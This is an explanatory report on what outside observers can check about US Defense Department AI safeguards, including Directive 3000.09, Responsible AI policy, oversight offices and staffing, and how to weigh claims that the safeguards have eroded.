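# What outside observers can verify about US military AI safeguards

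## The safeguards and who is responsible for them

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, regulates its use of artificial intelligence mainly through internal policy. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. A looser set of principles and plans, which DoD calls Responsible AI, covers all AI across the department, including business software. The department's AI safeguards are these rules and the reviews, tests, offices and monitoring that carry them out. People outside DoD dispute whether it has weakened the safeguards since January 2025, and most of them cannot observe how the safeguards work in practice.

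The safeguards have to cover many uses of AI. DoD had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific applications such as automatic target recognition, by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The best-known use case is Maven, a project started in 2017 that picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity.

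### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued on January 25, 2023, was still the latest version when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) came out in March 2026. It applies to every DoD organization and to every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided or manually guided munitions, or anything that is not a weapon system. Software like Maven, which identifies objects in images but does not fire weapons, therefore seems to fall outside the directive when it is not part of a weapon system.

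DoD's definitions depend on who picks the target, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that an operator fires at one column of tanks is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself in, while a drone that hunts for any tank of a given type is autonomous. If an operator can watch the drone and call off an attack, it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. Outside DoD, international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes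 continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports", according to the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", the usual shorthand for a person who selects each target. A US government white paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who decides to release an autonomous weapon over a certain area for a certain time could therefore meet the standard even if nobody approves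 the individual strikes. A report that DoD has a weapon that chooses its own targets does not, by itself, show that DoD has broken a rule.

The testing requirement is more concrete. All covered weapons, however they are purchased, must go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic trials, including trials against an adversary who adapts. The trials must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. Later changes to the system require further testing. The standard allows some risk, since the directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a number for what is acceptable.

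Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, an extra approval by top officials. It happens twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
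| Human judgment | The design has the features that make it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct it |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |
| Monitoring | Not yet required | A scheme is in place to catch changes in environment, data or use |

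Whether a review should have taken place depends on how far a weapon has progressed. For major programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, so research and early prototypes can go ahead without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so a prototype counts as fielded when a unit has it for real operations, but not when it is used in an exercise.

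Four classes of weapon need no senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed platforms, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at materiel (objects, not people);
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
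4. autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which would cover some kinds of jamming.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, with a sailor able to stop it, would fit the exemption for crewed platforms. The Congressional Research Service primer is slightly imprecise in describing the senior review as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", because the directive exempts any weapon that is only semi-autonomous. Exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on human judgment, testing and legal review. The directive also calls for DoD's purchasing guidance to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, so a written record should exist even where no senior official reviewed the weapon. An exemption or an approval can lapse. If a program substantially changes an approved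 weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment, so that it no longer fits what the officials approved, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

A weapon that needs the senior review can skip it if the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver, which any of the four reviewing officials may request "in cases of urgent military need". The glossary does not define urgent need, and the waiver clause sets no time limit. The waiver covers only the senior review and the checks that go with it, not the general duties to test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design for human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive.

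### Responsible AI

The other body of policy began with five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. DoD's AI is to be responsible (people use judgment and remain accountable), equitable (DoD takes steps to minimize unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the technology and can audit it), reliable (DoD tests it for defined uses throughout its life) and governable (people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways).

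The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary that May, which applied them to all of its AI "of any scale" and added six tenets for putting them into practice. In plain terms the tenets call for:

- governance, with clear oversight and accountability;
- "warfighter trust", which rests on training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- tools and policies for the whole life of an AI product, including how DoD buys it;
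- Responsible AI conditions in the formal requirements for new systems;
- cooperation with allies, industry and universities;
- a workforce able to do all this.

The same memorandum ordered a working council to turn the tenets into a plan within 150 days, or by October 2021. The plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in 2022. It lists 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigns each to a DoD office or organization. The military services and defense agencies, which DoD calls components, were to find the people and resources for their share of the tasks.

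A directive binds the whole department, but it is not a statute, and DoD can change it without the consent of Congress. The 2021 memorandum contained orders with deadlines, such as naming members of the council within 14 days, but its tenets state aims. No one can fail a targeting system for lack of "warfighter trust" until somebody writes down what the system has to do. The principles are hardly more exact, since "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" does not specify which steps or how little bias is acceptable. The 2022 plan is closer to a work program than to a rule.

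The principles have a firmer basis for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them along with the 2022 plan. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be consistent with the principles and the plan, and officials conducting a senior review must check this at both stages. No equivalent requirement applies to AI tools that are not part of a weapon, and for those the principles rest largely on the memoranda. A January 2026 strategy has since added its own interpretation of Responsible AI.

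### Who does what

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI policy; the initials also refer to the officer in charge. DoD created it under a December 2021 memorandum to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that as of June 2024 key policy documents were still drafts and the CDAO's responsibilities were "not clearly defined" to others in DoD. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), a charter issued that November, gives the CDAO primary policy oversight of AI development and deployment and the lead on AI assurance, including how DoD applies the ethical principles. The CDAO can also issue department-wide instructions within its field.

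The CDAO has an advisory role on weapons. It issues guidance on testing AI, evaluates the AI in autonomous weapons and has a seat on the working group that supports the senior review, but a weapon does not need its signature. The office's Responsible AI Division, whose staffing GAO has examined, had the task of building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Its Policy Branch looks for gaps in existing rules.

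On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, although the office's 2024 charter names the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", while the CDAO said it would speed the adoption of AI across DoD. The Under Secretary who now supervises the CDAO is also one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon for development.

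On November 13, 2026, DoD announced that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). It was renamed because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new term does not change existing AI regulations. CDAO remains the more useful name because the charter, the weapons directive and GAO's audit all use it, but anyone searching for newer records will need both names.

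The components do most of the work. They design and test the weapons, train and certify the operators, and submit a weapon for senior review when it needs one. This gives them a good deal of influence, because the reviewers depend on a component to recognize that its weapon is autonomous and not exempt. The working group can advise on that question if a component asks. Commanders in the field must also get approval before modifying or using a weapon in a way that takes it out of an exempt class.

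The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, which happens while a system is still being built. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for trials under realistic conditions and for collecting data afterward. The Director approves operational test plans only for major programs and others on the office's oversight list. Smaller programs have the same duty to test but may have no outside office approving their plans. Each DoD component must also get a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify. The review covers domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. DoD's General Counsel coordinates on the legal reviews of weapons that go to senior review.

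### What outsiders are allowed to see

An outside observer is anyone who has to judge these safeguards without working in the department. A senator on a defense committee and a graduate student are both outside observers, but the law treats them very differently.

The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions requiring DoD to inform Congress in recent National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defense policy. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and to explain it. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report to the committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act adds notice to Congress of any waiver. GAO, which works for Congress, can question officials and examine individual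 use cases, and did both for its October 2026 audit. The inspector general works inside DoD and reports to both Congress and the department's head.

The public gets what these bodies and DoD choose or are required to release. This includes the full text of Directive 3000.09, the CDAO's charter, GAO's published audits and inspector general reports, some of them redacted. The directive does not require DoD to make public the outcome of a senior review, the paperwork behind an exemption or the existence of a waiver. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

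The Department of Defense charter also requires the CDAO to get public affairs clearance for press statements and web content, and to deal with most of Congress through DoD's legislative affairs office. It authorizes the CDAO to classify information in its field, up to Top Secret.

Outside observers can lose access to even basic information about who is in charge. Vincent found that by late November 2026, the renamed office's website listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Stanley's principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had also named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven.

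## Turning a claim of erosion or continuity into questions that can be checked

A defender of DoD's AI safeguards may point to Directive 3000.09, and a critic may point to vacancies in an oversight office. Both can be right, because a rule can stay in force while the people who carry it out leave. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know which safeguard it is about and what earlier state it uses as a baseline.

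### What critics and defenders say

DoD's defense relies on Directive 3000.09 and on human control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news article from June 2026, an unnamed DoD official says that the military follows its policies, including "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributes that principle to the directive. The directive's standard is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, also described a more flexible approach in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports him saying that the military was developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

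DoD has also defended its staff cuts. In a May 27 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the office that oversees realistic weapons trials. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2026) reported that the memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

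Some outsiders accept part of this. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that a further update did not worry him much, because the military wants weapons that work reliably. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the barriers DoD has removed "long overdue for removal", but they also argue that DoD lacks the capacity to test what it is adopting.

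Critics of the written policy focus on the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as DoD then called itself, issued on January 9, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published on March 3, claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) is milder, saying that the strategy leaves out ethics but does not explicitly rescind the policy on human control.

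There is a similar disagreement over Responsible AI. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on government contracting, argues that the strategy redefines the term and abandons DoD's earlier practice of checking a system throughout its life. GAO wrote that the strategy "clarified" Responsible AI. DoD uses the same verb in the strategy itself, where the relevant heading, quoted by Defense One, begins with "Clarifying". Each verb implies a judgment, so it is better to compare the old and new texts than to count who uses which word.

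The strongest language is about staff. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* accuses Hegseth of having "gutted" the testing office. The Intercept (2026) used the same verb in July about DoD's center for preventing civilian casualties, citing a report that DoD had cut the center's staff and scrapped a database of civilian harm. Kane and Chaudhry say the Responsible AI office lost people to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. *Governance as a "Blocker"* describes an acquisition workforce "hollowed out" by retirements, buyouts and layoffs. These are four different groups of people, so readers can infer little about one from evidence about another.

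President Trump widened the dispute on June 5, 2026, with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered DoD to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum kept the language on human accountability from its Biden-era predecessor but dropped the earlier memorandum's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that any update that "significantly reduces safeguards" would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego 2026). DoD had not yet written the update, so the letter is not evidence that the directive had changed by June.

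None of these critics says outright that DoD has fielded an autonomous weapon without the required review, but DoD has disclosed too little for outsiders to rule it out. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also knew of no direct statement from DoD that it had not.

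### Six claims at four levels

These arguments come down to six claims, some of them blunter than anything a particular speaker has said. Each concerns at least one of four levels at which a safeguard can be strong or weak:

- **Policy in force:** the written rule as it now stands, with its exemptions and waivers.
- **Implementation capacity:** the staff, money, authority, tools and working bodies needed to carry out the rule.
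- **Procedure carried out:** a required review, test or check that somebody did on a particular system.
- **Result in the field:** how the system and its users behave once DoD has deployed it.

| Claim | Level | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The directive still stands, so safeguards are intact | Policy, with an inference to the other three levels | Which version was in force on a given date? What separate evidence is there on staff, reviews and results? |
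| DoD has redefined Responsible AI | Policy | Did DoD cancel or amend the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets or the 2022 plan, or did it add new text beside them? |
| DoD has hollowed out its oversight staff | Capacity | How many people worked in a named office on two different dates? |
| DoD fields autonomous weapons without the required review | Procedure | Is there a fielded weapon that meets the directive's definition, is not exempt, and has neither an approval nor a waiver? |
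| People still exercise judgment over every use of force | Result | In actual strikes, what did a person decide, with what information and in how much time? |
| The weakening began in 2025 | Any | What state was the same safeguard in before January 2025? |

Some of these claims are much easier to prove than to refute. One documented weapon that missed a required review would prove that DoD has skipped one, but outsiders cannot show that it never has without a full list of weapons and approvals. The claim about human judgment is easier to refute than to prove. A single strike without such judgment would refute it, but examples of well-supervised strikes cannot show that every strike involves it.

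*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the claim about human judgment also covers targeting software, which the usual reading of DoD Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says DoD is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. DoD could therefore comply fully with the directive while people approve machine-generated targets too quickly to judge them.

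### Why strength at one level does not carry over to the next

A written requirement can exist without the staff or bodies to fulfill it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional team to evaluate AI, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry found in August 2026 that DoD had set up none of the three, although every deadline had passed.

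The number of reviewing officials does not show how many reviews take place. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This does not show that DoD broke the rule, since every weapon up to then may have been exempt or not autonomous. Programs may also be able to avoid a check. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff of the testing office worried that the military services could use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to skip some realistic trials.

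A tested system can still fail in combat. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with a narrow job and had been tested for decades. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust the output. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operators had no way to question the sensors when the system's assumptions no longer held.

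Weak safeguards at one level do not reliably mean weak safeguards at another, either. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so practice in the field was stricter than the technology required. A terrible result also need not come from a failed AI safeguard. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

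### What a rule on the books is worth

The text of the directive matters because, while a rule is in force, officials have to follow it, obtain a waiver or break it. If DoD repealed the senior review, a program office could go ahead without asking anyone, and there would be no waiver to report to Congress.

A rule that officials neglect today can also be enforced later. A future Secretary or inspector general could compare a program's exemption paperwork with the rule that applied at the time. Officials who expect this have some reason to comply now, even if nobody is checking.

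Auditors need a standard too. GAO could count DoD's unfinished Responsible AI tasks because the 2022 plan lists them. Gallego's letter similarly treats the directive's requirements on testing, geographic limits and the ability to stop an attack as a minimum that an update should meet. Congress can go further and copy the text into law, which is easier when a rule already exists. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the next defense authorization bill would do this for some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons.

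It is uncertain how long the rule will last. DoD can change it without Congress, although a University of Oxford commentary notes that updating such directives usually takes a long time. NSPM-11 gave DoD 90 days. Keeping the rule may also matter less if DoD issues other guidance that conflicts with it. Defense One points out that the January strategy directed DoD to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts but did not mention the policy on human control, and that commanders might interpret the two differently or ignore the older one.

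On balance, retention is good evidence about the first level and makes recovery at the other levels easier, but it is not evidence that DoD has tested a given weapon.

### Missing baselines

The most common error in claims of erosion is to describe the present and assume that the past was better. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that three of 10 authorized Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026. That is a shortfall against the authorized number, but we can't tell whether the office shrank without knowing how many people worked there in 2024. It shrank badly if there were eight, but its staffing is unchanged if there were three.

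Sometimes nobody has collected the baseline needed to check a claim. GAO recommended that DoD set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. DoD planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Until DoD completes that work, observers have no official count for checking whether its AI workforce as a whole has shrunk or grown.

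Other cases have an old figure but no new one. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite these figures, say that nobody outside the program knows whether the gap has since closed or widened. Quoting the 60% as Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign would be wrong.

A claim that secrecy has increased also needs a baseline. DoD's refusal to discuss senior reviews predates the current administration. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through the process. DoD gave its more open answer in 2019, so it became less forthcoming on this point sometime between 2019 and 2023.

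Staffing at the testing office can be compared before and after Hegseth's May 2025 memo. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* made that comparison and judged the data reliable enough to report the change. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) adds that the number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Staffing counts are comparable only if they cover the same people. GAO's staffing chart includes administrative staff but leaves out military personnel, while the Stimson Center describes an order to reduce the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, 45 in total. Military Times also gives a figure of 45, for September 2025, and calls it a partial recovery. Before accepting that, a reader should check whether the lower earlier figure left out military staff.

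### Safeguards that DoD never built

A second error is to treat an absent safeguard as one that somebody removed. DoD never set up the three AI bodies in the 2026 defense act, which is a failure to strengthen oversight, and possibly to obey Congress, but not the removal of a safeguard. If The Intercept's account is right, DoD did remove one when it scrapped the civilian-harm database.

Several weaknesses are older than the current administration. In 2024, DoD OIG, the inspector general's office, criticized overdue CDAO policies that had already caused confusion between the CDAO and DoD's Chief Information Office. Within weeks of the new directive's release, Human Rights Watch (2023) called it "an inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says both that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its testing and its assessment of civilian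 harm, and that Biden's rules on AI risk were "inadequate to begin with". These two claims are compatible but need separate evidence, because proof that the old rules were poor does not show that DoD has since weakened them.

Dates also need to be checked for each safeguard, because "the weakening began in 2025" could be true of one and false of another. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of GAO's October audit, reports that the council coordinating Responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. The lapse therefore began before the change of administration and continued for months after it. The cut to the testing office, by contrast, has a specific date and a signed order.

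Even a clear drop in an office's staff in 2025 may not have been aimed at AI oversight. MeriTalk, citing GAO, reports that DoD's civilian workforce shrank by more than 78,000 people that year, or about 10%. Smaller reductions were under way earlier. GAO found that 22 of 40 DoD components had planned civilian cuts in at least one of the fiscal years 2023 to 2025. An office that lost 10% of its staff may therefore have just shared in the general reduction. The general reduction does not explain the cut to the testing office, which lost more than half its staff under an order that named it. But that office oversees trials of all kinds of major weapons, so the order is poor evidence of hostility to AI safeguards in particular. Whatever the motive, the office has less capacity to oversee the testing of weapons that use AI.

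### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

A small calculation with invented probabilities shows how much a baseline helps. Suppose an oversight office is thinly staffed either because DoD cut its staff or because DoD never filled the posts. The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is its probability if DoD cut staff divided by its probability if DoD never filled the posts. Multiplying the prior odds of a cut by this ratio gives the updated odds.

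An outsider who checks the office once finds three of its 10 posts filled. Suppose the probability of seeing such a shortfall is 0.6 if DoD cut the staff and 0.4 if it never hired them. The shortfall is then 1.5 times as likely under a cut (0.6 ÷ 0.4), which is only weak evidence that DoD made one.

Now suppose the outsider finds dated staff lists that show a fall from eight filled posts to three. If DoD cut the staff, the probability of finding such lists might be only 0.5, because good records often don't exist or stay secret. If DoD never staffed the office, the probability might still be 0.05, because the earlier list could be wrong or include people who worked elsewhere. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10.

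| Starting odds that DoD cut the staff | After the single observation (× 1.5) | After the recorded fall (× 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| 1 to 4 (20%) | 1.5 to 4 (27%) | 10 to 4 (71%) |

A skeptic who started at 20% is still doubtful after the single observation but changes their mind after seeing the record of a fall. Multiplying the two ratios to get 15 would be wrong, because the recorded fall already includes the fact that three people remain. News reports can overlap in the same way. Oliverio and Bot Mutiny both describe GAO's staffing finding, so they count as one observation.

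A record showing that staff numbers fell is much less informative about motive. "DoD cut the staff" could describe a cut aimed at AI oversight or a buyout offered to the whole department. If the targeted cut would produce the record with probability 0.5 and the general buyout with probability 0.4, the record is only 1.25 times as likely under the targeted cut. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as an order naming the office or figures showing that comparable offices lost far fewer people.

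## Checking which policies are in force

Written policy is the easiest of the four levels for an outsider to check, because DoD publishes most of its department-wide rules on one website. It may take only a few minutes to find out whether a rule is still in force, but it takes longer to find out whether another document has changed what the rule means or who can waive it.

### Which documents outrank others

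| Document | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The law requiring DoD to tell Congress about waivers of the senior review |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Directive 3000.09 |
| Instruction | Senior officials below them | Instruction 5025.01, the rulebook for DoD's own policy documents |
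| Strategy or other memorandum | Whoever signs it | The AI strategy of January 2026 |

The division between directives and instructions comes from the Department of Defense's *5025 01 Change Summary*, an older guide to the rulebook. The current version, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), took effect on January 20, 2026.

DoD officials cannot waive a statute unless the statute lets them. Without a new statute, the Secretary can redistribute existing powers but not create new ones, as a recent plan for a new military command shows. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that DoD needs authority from Congress to create a unified command for drones and robots. According to the memo, dated November 30, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

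A presidential memorandum binds DoD, but people outside the government have little means of enforcing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) creates no right enforceable in court, so an advocacy group cannot sue based on the memorandum alone if DoD misses a deadline the memorandum sets. NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to amend Directive 3000.09 rather than amending it directly.

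Strategies and memorandums are harder to rank, because their force depends on who signed them and whether they contain orders. The Department of War strategy of January 9, 2026 is a memorandum from Hegseth, and much of it consists of sentences beginning "I direct". Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary, approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The strategy is less formal than the directive, but it is newer and comes from a higher official. Where the two conflict, an outsider cannot tell from the texts alone which one a program office will follow.

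### Looking up a directive

The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, a public table on DoD's official issuances website, is the place to start. It lists each directive's number, issue date, subject, latest change, related memorandums and responsible office. Searching for the number alone is safest because directives that DoD issued or changed in 2026 have the prefix "DoWD" instead of "DoDD", so a search for "DoDD 3000.09" could miss a new version.

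The next things to check are the date of issue and the date of the latest change, which can be decades apart. The directive on managing civilian personnel dates from November 1996, but DoD changed it in March 2026. A change number does not always mean that the policy itself has changed, because DoD also numbers its administrative corrections. The old rulebook, Department of Defense (2016), had such an administrative change in May 2019. A complete reissue can also be partly routine. When DoD announced the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, it gave several reasons for the reissue, including a requirement to reissue directives within certain periods.

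Some entries in the table are of limited use to outsiders. Opening the directive that assigns responsibility for countering small drones requires a DoD login certificate. Another entry, from 2000, reads only "Classified Title". According to the Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances*, the division that runs the public website also runs one on a classified system. For a restricted directive, an outsider can often learn the subject, the date and the responsible office, but not what the rule requires. DoD has cleared Directive 3000.09 for public release, so outsiders can read the main text.

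The third step is to look for memorandums that alter the directive, which the table lists in a separate column. For the CDAO's 2024 charter, the table lists one memorandum, with a number ending in 25. This is probably the August 2025 order that placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A reader who opened only the charter would get the office's chain of command wrong.

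A separate list, the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, covers temporary policy on time-sensitive matters. The Department of Defense's overview, *DoD Issuances*, limits these memorandums to one year, but DoD can extend them. One from July 2013 had been changed six times and was still on the list in May 2026. The list gives each memorandum's expiry date and, for some, the related permanent rule.

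Many of the Secretary's memorandums may be on neither list. According to a Department of Defense help page, the issuance system handles only directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and one internal type. For anything else, outsiders depend on press releases, reporters and leaks. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had used a memo to create a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November he replaced a recent memo on buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Anyone quoting such a memo should give its date and check for a later copy.

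A memo can affect Directive 3000.09 without mentioning it. The directive assigns the job of submitting weapons for senior review to the heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command, and the directors of defense agencies and field activities. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is not on that list, although DoD intends to ask Congress for powers that would let the command buy weapons. The review requirement applies across DoD, so the command's weapons would not be exempt. But unless DoD revises the directive or otherwise assigns the job, nobody at the command would have an explicit duty to request a review.

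The fourth step is to compare the current text with the earlier one, line by line. As of 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances* home page offered cancelled documents only to holders of a DoD access card, so outsiders have to find old versions elsewhere. Saving a copy of any current directive before DoD replaces it avoids this search.

Comparing two versions of a policy can mislead if the reader doesn't check how terms are defined. In 2012, an autonomous weapon was defined as one that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported at the time. The 2023 version says only "by an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the requirement is the same. This fits the account of Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the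 update, who told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change". The same phrase would mean something very different if a future glossary allowed software to count as an operator.

The last step is to check a policy's exemptions and definitions, and who can waive it, and to look for waiver powers in other documents. Under Directive 3000.09, only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. But the Department of War strategy ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where DoD must eliminate "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said he had established a team with this power.

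Because Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, the strategy, read literally, would let the board waive the directive's senior review and even its testing rules, which the Deputy Secretary cannot waive. There is a reasonable case against this reading, since the strategy does not mention the directive and lawyers often hold that a specific provision, such as the directive's own waiver clause, prevails over a general one. The texts settle neither this question nor whether a waiver from the board would trigger the notice to Congress described in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. For anyone worried about erosion of the safeguards, the board's waiver power deserves more attention than the directive's date, because the board could set aside a rule for one program without any change to the official table.

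### Has DoD replaced Directive 3000.09?

NSPM-11 gave DoD 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. On August 13, the official table still listed the directive with a date of January 25, 2023, no change number and no related memorandum, so the 2023 text was in force that day. Because DoD still had three weeks left, the entry does not show whether it met the deadline.

At least one website reported the update as done within days of the memorandum. Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (2026) described the update as "independently confirmed as having occurred", but the same page showed 86 days remaining until the deadline and listed publication of the new text among the things to watch for. It also acknowledged that its writers had not retrieved the text of NSPM-11 and that the confirmation might refer to "a prior update". They had most likely found the 2023 revision. The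 official table, two months later, contradicts any claim that DoD had published a new directive in June.

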